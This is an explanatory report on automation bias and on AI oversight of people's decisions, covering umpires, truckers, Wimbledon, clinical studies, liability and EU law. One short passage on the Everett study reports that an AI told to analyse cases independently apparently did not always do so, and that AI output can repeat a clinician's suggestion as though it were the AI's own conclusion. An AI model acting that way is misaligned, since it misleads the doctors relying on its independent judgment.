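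Players also leave many wrong calls unchallenged. When a call was wrong by between one and three inches and the team still had a challenge, batters challenged only 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers 31% to 65%. So how much a team benefits depends on how well its players challenge. According to one calculation reported by the Associated Press, challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds a net 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4.

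Lee and colleagues used 4.1 million pitches to compare umpires' calls in 2026 with the trend over the previous eleven seasons. They estimated the boundary where calls switched from ball to strike, which reflects an umpire's threshold, and the sharpness of the switch, which reflects how well he tells pitches apart. In 2026 the boundary moved inwards, closer to the ABS zone, by more than the trend predicted, but the switch was about as sharp as predicted.

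The smaller zone meant far fewer wrongly called strikes. Umpires called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs that were outside the zone but within three inches of its edge, compared with an average of 41.9% from 2015 to 2025. For four-seam fastballs inside the zone and within three inches of its edge, the rate of wrong "ball" calls stayed at about 15%. For changeups, a slower pitch, that rate rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

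Baseball umpires, like tennis officials, changed their threshold for making a call, but perhaps for a different reason. They called fewer strikes after the league introduced challenges. If they had mainly feared having their mistakes exposed, they should have called more, because pitchers and catchers, who want strikes, challenged wrong calls more often than batters did. The umpires may instead have been learning a new strike zone. The league adopted ABS's definition of the zone at the same time as the challenges, so the data can't separate the effects of the two changes. Fear of exposure may still have played a part, since Almog and colleagues cite another study of the 2026 season in which uneven pressure from challenges shifted umpires' thresholds within games.

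Individual corrections had a short-lived effect. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire became more willing to call strikes near that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. A weaker change followed the opposite correction, but it could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues did not detect either effect at the start of the umpire's next game, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

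Umpires also treated batters more equally in 2026. Batters with several All-Star selections used to get a smaller strike zone, so pitches near the edge were more likely to be called balls, but that advantage narrowed.

### Truck drivers and electronic logs

Review in sport covers nearly everything that matters about a line call or a pitch. At work, a system usually measures only part of the job, and people can respond by changing how they do the parts it doesn't measure. Tesla drivers did something similar when they learned how long they could look away before getting a reminder.

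The United States limits truck drivers' hours to reduce fatigue. Drivers may work up to 14 hours a day (Congressional Research Service, *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers*, 2020). Many used to keep their own logs on paper, which were easy to falsify. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), from the US truck safety regulator FMCSA, required them to use electronic devices from 18 December 2017. These devices give inspectors a record that is much harder to fake, though they are not AI and do not correct anything themselves.

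The federal government predicted that requiring electronic monitoring devices in trucks would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that prediction, as described in University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Drivers obeyed the limits on driving hours more. The most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, the researchers write in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*.

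Crashes did not fall, and among carriers with two to 20 trucks they rose by 9%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving rose among carriers of every size. The researchers attribute this to drivers speeding up to cover more miles, and earn more, in the hours they had left. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving for 11 hours at 60 mph but recording only ten hours. If the device holds him to ten hours, he has to average 66 mph to earn the same.

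Overdrive's *Study* (2022) describes the link between the rule and the crashes as a correlation, and a busier year for freight could have had a similar effect. But unsafe driving increased more among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before, as one would expect if the rule was the cause.

A critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* says that speeding violations have fallen, though he doesn't dispute the crash figures. Carriers often adopt tracking systems along with the logs, and he attributes the drop to these systems, which also show carriers a truck's speed. His evidence is partly anecdotal. If he is right, drivers sped up only where nobody was measuring their speed, and a carrier that monitors hours should also monitor speed.

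It is less clear whether people react differently because the reviewer is a machine. Tennis officials might have changed their calls in the same way if a colleague with a video replay had reviewed them, and Almog and colleagues can't separate the effect of AI review from the effect of review in general. They cite two studies in which the kind of assessor did matter. Job seekers changed how they applied when they expected AI to assess them instead of people, and workers changed the quantity and quality of their output when AI evaluated it.

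How people respond may also depend on whether they understand the standard. A tennis official whose call is overturned on a challenge can see where the ball landed. Lee and colleagues cite research on workers who couldn't understand the algorithm their online platform used to rate them. Some experimented to see what would raise their scores, and others cut back their activity on the platform.

### Wimbledon without line judges

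Reviewing people's decisions can improve or distort how they first decide, but only if people still make those decisions. From 2007 to 2024, Wimbledon players could challenge line judges' calls, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would check them. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced the line judges with Hawk-Eye, which now makes every line call instead of reviewing only the ones players challenge.

Associated Press' *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) reports that someone mistakenly switched off the line-calling system during a fourth-round match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, and three points passed before anyone noticed. On the third, Kartal hit a shot beyond the baseline, but the system didn't call it out. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and ordered a replay. Pavlyuchenkova had been one point from winning the game but lost it, though she went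 on to win the match.

With line judges on court, the players would have lost only their right to challenge, and a judge would probably have called Kartal's shot out. Without them, the fault left the shot uncalled. The fault was also hard to notice, because an automated caller stays silent when a ball lands in, so on most shots a working system and a failed one sound the same. Trading firms missed gaps in their surveillance for years for much the same reason.

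Several people could still have caught the failure. Two other officials should have told Helwerth that the system was down. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said he could have ruled on the shot himself, as he had on the two points before. She assumed he didn't because he felt he hadn't seen it properly. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he thought the ball was out.

In an opinion piece posted by Armstrong (2025), the management professor Feng Li argues that players also lost a person they could question. Li writes that Wimbledon didn't seem to offer a human override during matches. Bolton's account contradicts that, but an override gives players little protection if the umpire hesitates to use it. Wimbledon kept about 80 former line judges as assistants, but they couldn't make calls.

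Two British players, Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper, doubted the system's accuracy. When line judges made the first call, their judgement on every close ball could be compared with Hawk-Eye's. Now the main source of a second opinion is the chair umpire, who also has to run the match. A light showing the umpire whether the system was on would be a cheap remedy for a fault like the one in Kartal's match, but it would not help him notice a wrong call by a working system.

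## Preventing undue deference to the system

Nobody noticed at first that Wimbledon's line-calling system was turned off because people took the lack of a call to mean the ball was in. This was an omission error. Automation bias also includes commission errors, in which people follow wrong alerts. Emergency doctors in Seoul followed some wrong alerts while overriding most of the others, so people can ignore too many alerts and still defer to some of the wrong ones.

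### Why people defer

Nobody can check everything, so people look hardest where they expect a problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. For example, a radiologist can spend less time on images that software has cleared and more on those it has flagged. If the software is good, this probably helps patients overall, but it doesn't help those whose cancer the software missed.

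People trust a system more as its record of correct alerts grows. If the last 200 alerts were right, the next one probably is too, but that record is weak evidence when the patient is unusual. People trust human experts in this way too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

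A heavy workload makes checking harder. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. People also defer more when an output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A doctor can look up a maximum dose in seconds, but may have to work through the whole case again to check a suggested diagnosis.

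Incentives often favour agreeing with the system, even without legal pressure to do so. In Shanghai, a doctor has to write a reason for going against a warning but not for following it.

But some deference is warranted. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve accuracy on average. The AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure, but they gave its output too little weight. A remedy that only made them more suspicious of the AI would have made them less accurate.

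### Abandoning a correct decision

In the best-known experiment on commission errors, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences.

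A randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

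The doctors with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the difference in those cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

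The trial shows that wrong advice led to worse results than right advice, but not how much worse than no advice. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. A third group without AI would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

In oversight, the system objects after the person has already decided. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement closer to this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors.

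The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The cited sources seemed to matter a great deal. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. But the doctors judged the sources themselves, and those the AI had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in them.

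Some older evidence comes from software that checks clinicians. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

Experience sometimes protects people from undue deference to AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI but only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times either way. They may have recognised the harmless features at a glance, whereas even experts have more room for doubt when rating a mammogram.

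These experiments show that people are susceptible, but the error rates in the experiments are too high to show how often harm occurs in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a more realistic figure from a randomized crossover trial, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists adopted the error and did worse in 12 of those readings, which is 10% of the wrong suggestions but only 0.2% of all readings. The AI improved readings more often than it worsened them.

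### Taking silence as approval

Omission errors are harder to study because there is no alert whose effect researchers can trace. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed, and the readers' median sensitivity for these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on points in these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

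Wrong marks did not have the same effect. On 14 mammograms where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and only 21% without. The AI round always came second, so the study can't rule out that the readers had simply become less willing to call anything suspicious, which would have led them to both miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. However, the change in eye movements suggests that the AI did affect how they searched.

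In ordinary screening, mammogram readers have good reason to trust the software when it marks nothing. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 have cancer. The software marks 48 of the women with cancer and 940 healthy women. Of the 9,012 women it leaves unmarked, only 12 have cancer, so a reader who treats every unmarked mammogram as clear will be right 750 times out of 751 but will miss a fifth of all the cancers.

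Taib and colleagues conclude that hospitals should set the AI's threshold with these missed cancers in mind. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but produce more marks to examine. Readers took 34 seconds on cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds on those with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

### Does deciding first help?

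People might seem less likely to give up an answer once they have committed to it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that varied when 70 US doctors consulted an AI on difficult written cases. One group used a customised GPT-4 from the start. The other worked out its own answers with conventional resources, then entered them and received the AI's opinion.

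Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The doctors who went first had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, so both arrangements helped.

This result is weak evidence about undue deference, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone did at least as well as either group. A doctor who always deferred to it would have scored well. A proper test would show people the same wrong output in both orders.

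Chanda's dermatologists all gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the proportion might have been higher if they hadn't answered first. In an analysis of 27 people solving a different kind of task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of adopting the AI's by 42%, after adjusting for whether the AI was right. So answering first may protect a confident person from bad advice, but it could equally make them reject good advice.

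People who review a first judgment do not always defer more to an AI than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI instead of a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

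Having the person decide first also creates a risk that the AI will defer to them. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem, in which a clinician's suggestion reappears in the AI's output as though the AI had reached it independently. A simple precaution is to withhold the person's conclusion from the AI until it has produced its own. This would work for an AI that reads X-rays, but not for one that checks prescriptions.

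### Why a better system can be harder to check

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on human oversight of AI. As an AI's errors become rarer, someone still has to look for them, but nearly every check finds nothing, so keeping that person vigilant costs more.

In a simplified example, a hospital asks a pharmacist to check the verdicts of its prescription software. A careful check catches any error, but he would need $1 to make the effort worthwhile. A missed error costs the hospital $5,000. The hospital can't see whether he has checked carefully, so it pays him a bonus whenever the final verdict proves right.

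If he doesn't check, he loses the bonus only when the software is wrong. If the software's error rate is e, checking therefore gains him e × bonus on average, so the bonus must be at least $1/e to make the effort worthwhile. But the hospital has to pay it on every correct case, including those the software would have gotten right without him.

| Software's error rate | Bonus needed per case | Average harm a check prevents |
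|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $500 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 |

At a 1% error rate, $1 of effort prevents $50 of harm, but the hospital would have to pay $100 to get that effort. The payment equals the harm prevented at an error rate of about 1.4%. Below that rate, the hospital is better off letting errors through, even though checking is still worth the effort until the rate falls to 0.02%. Wharton adds that an organisation might even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

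Many people keep checking without a bonus because they take pride in the job and fear that a patient could die. Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails, but that argument comes from economic theory, not from observing pharmacists at work.

It helps if people know where the system is weak. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of cases overall, but 90% of its errors concern children, who make up 5% of patients. Its error rate for children is then 18%, and a bonus of about $6 would be enough to get people to check those cases. Faas's participants also preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses and for borderline cases.

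Oversight also weakens a person's incentive to check their own work. If a doctor makes an error in one prescription in 100 and the software catches 90% of her errors, rereading a prescription prevents a lasting error once in 1,000 times. If the software catches 99%, rereading prevents one only once in 10,000 times. She may reasonably stop rereading, but then any fault in the software will expose more patients to her errors.

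### Losing the skill to disagree

People can reject a wrong verdict only if they can still do the task well enough to recognise the error. Some of the most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before their centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

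The study covered 1,443 examinations, but nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors. As Sánchez notes, a different mix of patients, the season or some other change over those months could explain part of the decline. The study also can't show whether any loss lasted.

A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

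| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection differed significantly before and after AI. This isn't a direct replication, because the study counted only larger polyps and could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall to about 23%. The software had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had about two years of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

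Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures later among trainees who had learned with AI, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Loss of skill is a plausible risk that hospitals should measure, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually happens.

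### Which remedies work?

Two studies suggest that explanations are not enough to prevent undue deference, even though seeing a system's reasons could help a person spot a bad one. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice, including plain-language explanations. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. About two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice.

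In a small but more encouraging study, six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases where the AI was deliberately set to contradict the correct reading, but in only about 17% when the software highlighted the areas behind its result, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. A radiologist can check a highlighted area by looking at it, while a fluent paragraph may take as much work to check as the original case. That difference would be consistent with the mixed results, but a study of six readers is too small to confirm it. Chanda's study suggests that citing sources isn't enough, because a source can appear to support a wrong answer.

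Some evidence supports making people reason before they accept advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Because the study combined the two, it is unclear how much the reflection contributed. A hospital could apply the idea by asking doctors for a reason when they accept a high-stakes alert as well as when they override one. This would also remove the incentive to agree just to avoid giving a reason. But doctors who already pick meaningless reasons for overrides might do the same when they accept alerts, so it seems best to ask for reasons on only a few alerts.

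Showing the system's uncertainty can help people judge when to trust it. *First Impressions* also cites an experiment outside medicine in which displaying a confidence score helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy. In the radiology research by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, however, uncertain AI recommendations harmed performance. Rajpurkar proposes giving clinicians the AI's help only when they are unsure. That may suit an adviser, but an overseer that followed this rule would not flag the mistakes people make confidently, which they are least likely to catch themselves.

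To reduce omission errors, the display should at least distinguish "no problem found" from "not checked". Penda's green tick could also show how often physicians have found errors in visits that received the tick.

General training in AI did not prevent deference in the Pakistani trial. It may have reduced it, but all the participants had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Training people on the mistakes of the particular system they use seems more promising than another general course, because known weaknesses are much easier to check.

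Regular practice without the system is the usual proposal for preserving skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares it to pilots flying without autopilot. Sánchez suggests auditing unassisted performance at intervals, but adds that nobody knows how often to do it or how large a decline such an audit could detect. Practising without the system can also mean worse care for patients. In one randomized trial of 685 people, AI raised adenoma detection during colonoscopy from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients for every 100 they examined without it. Practising on recorded cases would avoid this problem, but wouldn't train doctors to handle the instrument.

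Planted errors address the incentive problem most directly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proposes paying people partly according to hidden audits, and shows mathematically that this can sustain effort at a finite cost. In the pharmacist example, the hospital could plant an error in 5% of cases and pay $20 for each one he catches. Checking would then earn him an average of $1 a case, however rare real errors became. Without planted errors, the same average would require a $1,000 bonus for each error caught at an error rate of 0.1%.

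The hospital would also learn how often he follows wrong alerts and how often he misses errors the software did not flag. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone must make sure none reaches a patient. People who know that some alerts are deliberately false may start to doubt the true ones, so a hospital should try the method in simulated cases before using it on a ward.

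## Deciding who is responsible

Planted errors and better displays can make mistakes rarer, but some will still harm people. Someone then has to decide whether to blame the person the system was checking, the employer that installed it, the company that made it, or the regulator that allowed or required it.

Moral and legal responsibility have different tests. In moral philosophy, a person is usually responsible for a bad outcome only if her actions helped to cause it and she understood the situation well enough (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026, *Don't blame me*). In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. US juries usually decide whether the doctor was careful enough, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical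 Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose hospital software checks a doctor's prescriptions and a patient comes to harm. There are four cases to consider.

If the doctor overrode a correct alert, she is the obvious person to blame, because the software warned her and the record shows that she went ahead. Her best defence is that the hospital had made correct alerts hard to recognise. If 900 of the last 1,000 alerts were wrong, the hospital should have expected doctors to dismiss some of the correct ones by mistake. The software's maker may share the blame if the alert's wording was vague.

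She may instead have followed a wrong alert and withdrawn a drug the patient needed. The final decision was hers, so the patient can argue that she should have checked. But the maker wrote the rule or trained the model, and the hospital chose to use it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that when nobody can see how a model reached its result, it is hard to prove what caused the error. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% wanted the manufacturer to share it.

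*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that in Romania a doctor is usually liable only if she was at fault, while liability for defective equipment can arise without fault. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive extends no-fault liability more clearly to software. A patient injured by a defective program will be able to claim from its maker without proving negligence, but only if the program reached the market after that date.

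In the third case, the software wrongly blocks the doctor. One patient in the Philadelphia trial waited three days for an antibiotic after such a block. The doctor had tried to order the right treatment, so the people who wrote and approved the rule bear most of the responsibility. She bears some of it if she had been told that she could lift the block with a phone call. A regulator that required the block would share the responsibility, which is one reason for NHTSA to be cautious about a device that can stop every new car from starting.

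Finally, the software may have failed to give an alert when it should have. The doctor made the original error and would have been responsible for it if there had been no software. The missing alert excuses her only if she had good reason to rely on the system, for example because the hospital had told staff that the software checked every dose. The hospital is at fault if it never tested the system. Financial regulators have fined firms for faulty surveillance on similar grounds.

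Regulators seldom pay damages, but investigators can still fault their rules, as they did after the Überlingen collision.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to the accident often gets more of the moral and legal blame than her limited control justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person in a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failure.

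One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on suggested there was too much water. The operators therefore shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The managers' decision not to shut down the reactor received less attention, although they had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

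In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car drove itself, to avoid erratic behaviour. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, even if she got too much of it.

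The same thing can happen when AI oversees people. A doctor who may override any alert has little chance of picking out the correct ones if she has only a few seconds and most alerts are wrong. Her power to override makes her look in control, but its main effect is that she gets the blame. The software's records may make this worse, because they show the doctor's click but may not show who chose the alert threshold, unless the hospital records every change to its rules, as Yuyao does.

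### When the system leaves one option

Faas and colleagues tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. Each of 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. It left six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among those available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant had a failure to judge.

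Participants with only one available action made better decisions in the first nine videos than the other groups. They also felt less responsible for the crash, saw less connection between their actions and the outcome, and felt they had understood less. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

The AI therefore made the task safer only when it left people no real choice, which was also when they felt less responsible. They could still reject the one remaining action but did so in only about 3% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

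Faas and colleagues find it promising that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing some of the options did not measurably improve safety, so the experiment gives designers little reason to do it. Leaving only one option did improve safety, but that gain depended on the AI making no mistakes. If real software left only a wrong option, the person could do little to prevent an accident.

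It is unclear whether participants blamed the AI more when they had no choice. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the group with one available action and the group with six. The participants were also not drone experts and had nothing at stake. Still, those with only one action had good reason to feel less responsible, because they had less control. The problem arises if an employer or a court continues to treat such a person as the one who decided.

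### How mock jurors judge disagreement

Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years, so researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might treat a doctor who disagrees with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study with more than 1,300 participants. In one of the study's two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sued.

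| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were much harsher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they were slightly more lenient than the first group, but that six-point difference could be due to chance, so the AI's miss gave her little protection on its own. Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more lenient. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right until they are told otherwise.

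The same team later tested whether it matters when the radiologist looks at the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports results from 282 mock jurors. When the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care. When she had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53% did, although she reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases.

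Reading first is closer to oversight, so a doctor who overrides an alert about her own prescription may face less blame than the first study suggests. However, neither study involved prescriptions.

It may also matter whether the doctor gave the usual treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table regroups the average ratings from 1,202 US adults by the dose the patient received.

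| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The doctor was therefore rated lowest when she gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. The 248 German physicians in the study also rated that decision lowest, which matters because German courts depend on medical experts.

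The differences were modest, and all the averages were above the midpoint of the scale even though the patient had been harmed. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, so attitudes may have changed since. But *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had already found the same pattern among US adults, which suggests it is fairly stable.

### Alerts as evidence

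A doctor who overrides an alert may create evidence that could be used against her. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images, where a patient's lawyer could find them years later. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies of mock jurors, says of radiologists, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The EDPS also warns that people may not override a system because they fear it will turn out to be right.

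This can lead to defensive compliance, in which a person follows an alert to protect herself even though she thinks it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist believes a flagged scan has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a real bleed. Another scan would cost $500, and missing a bleed would do $300,000 of harm. By the threshold rule, the second scan is worthwhile only if the chance is above about one in 600, so she should override the flag. But the patient or an insurer pays for the scan, while she would face the lawsuit over a missed bleed, so ordering the scan is safer for her at almost any probability.

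Logs can also protect her. If an alert was wrong 95 of the last 100 times it appeared, that is important evidence in her favour, and the first juror study suggests a jury would consider it. But a log that contains only the alert and the word "overridden" leaves out most of what could explain her decision. Keeping no log would remove the pressure to comply, but the hospital would then struggle to find its bad rules, and an injured patient would lose evidence.

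### What the law gives monitored people

People can dispute an alert, or a penalty based on one, only if they know the system exists and can reach someone who can change the result. EU law provides for both, but several of the main rules don't apply yet.

Under the European Union's AI Act, employers will have to inform workers before using a high-risk system to monitor and evaluate them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, those people will need to be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

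Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs monitoring software in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

Article 14 may also help monitored workers less than it seems to. It requires somebody to oversee the AI, and the employer can give that job to a manager. The manager could then overrule the system when it flags a worker, but the worker would have no right to overrule it herself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests of human oversight, ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. A manager who approves every alert without reading it might well pass a checklist test.

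The AI Act also entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The postponement doesn't expressly cover this right, but the rules defining which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't rely on this right before then.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since 2 February 2025. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, and its preamble mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers and pilots to prevent accidents. A trucking company may therefore use a camera to detect whether a driver is falling asleep, but it would need a medical or safety reason to detect whether he is angry.

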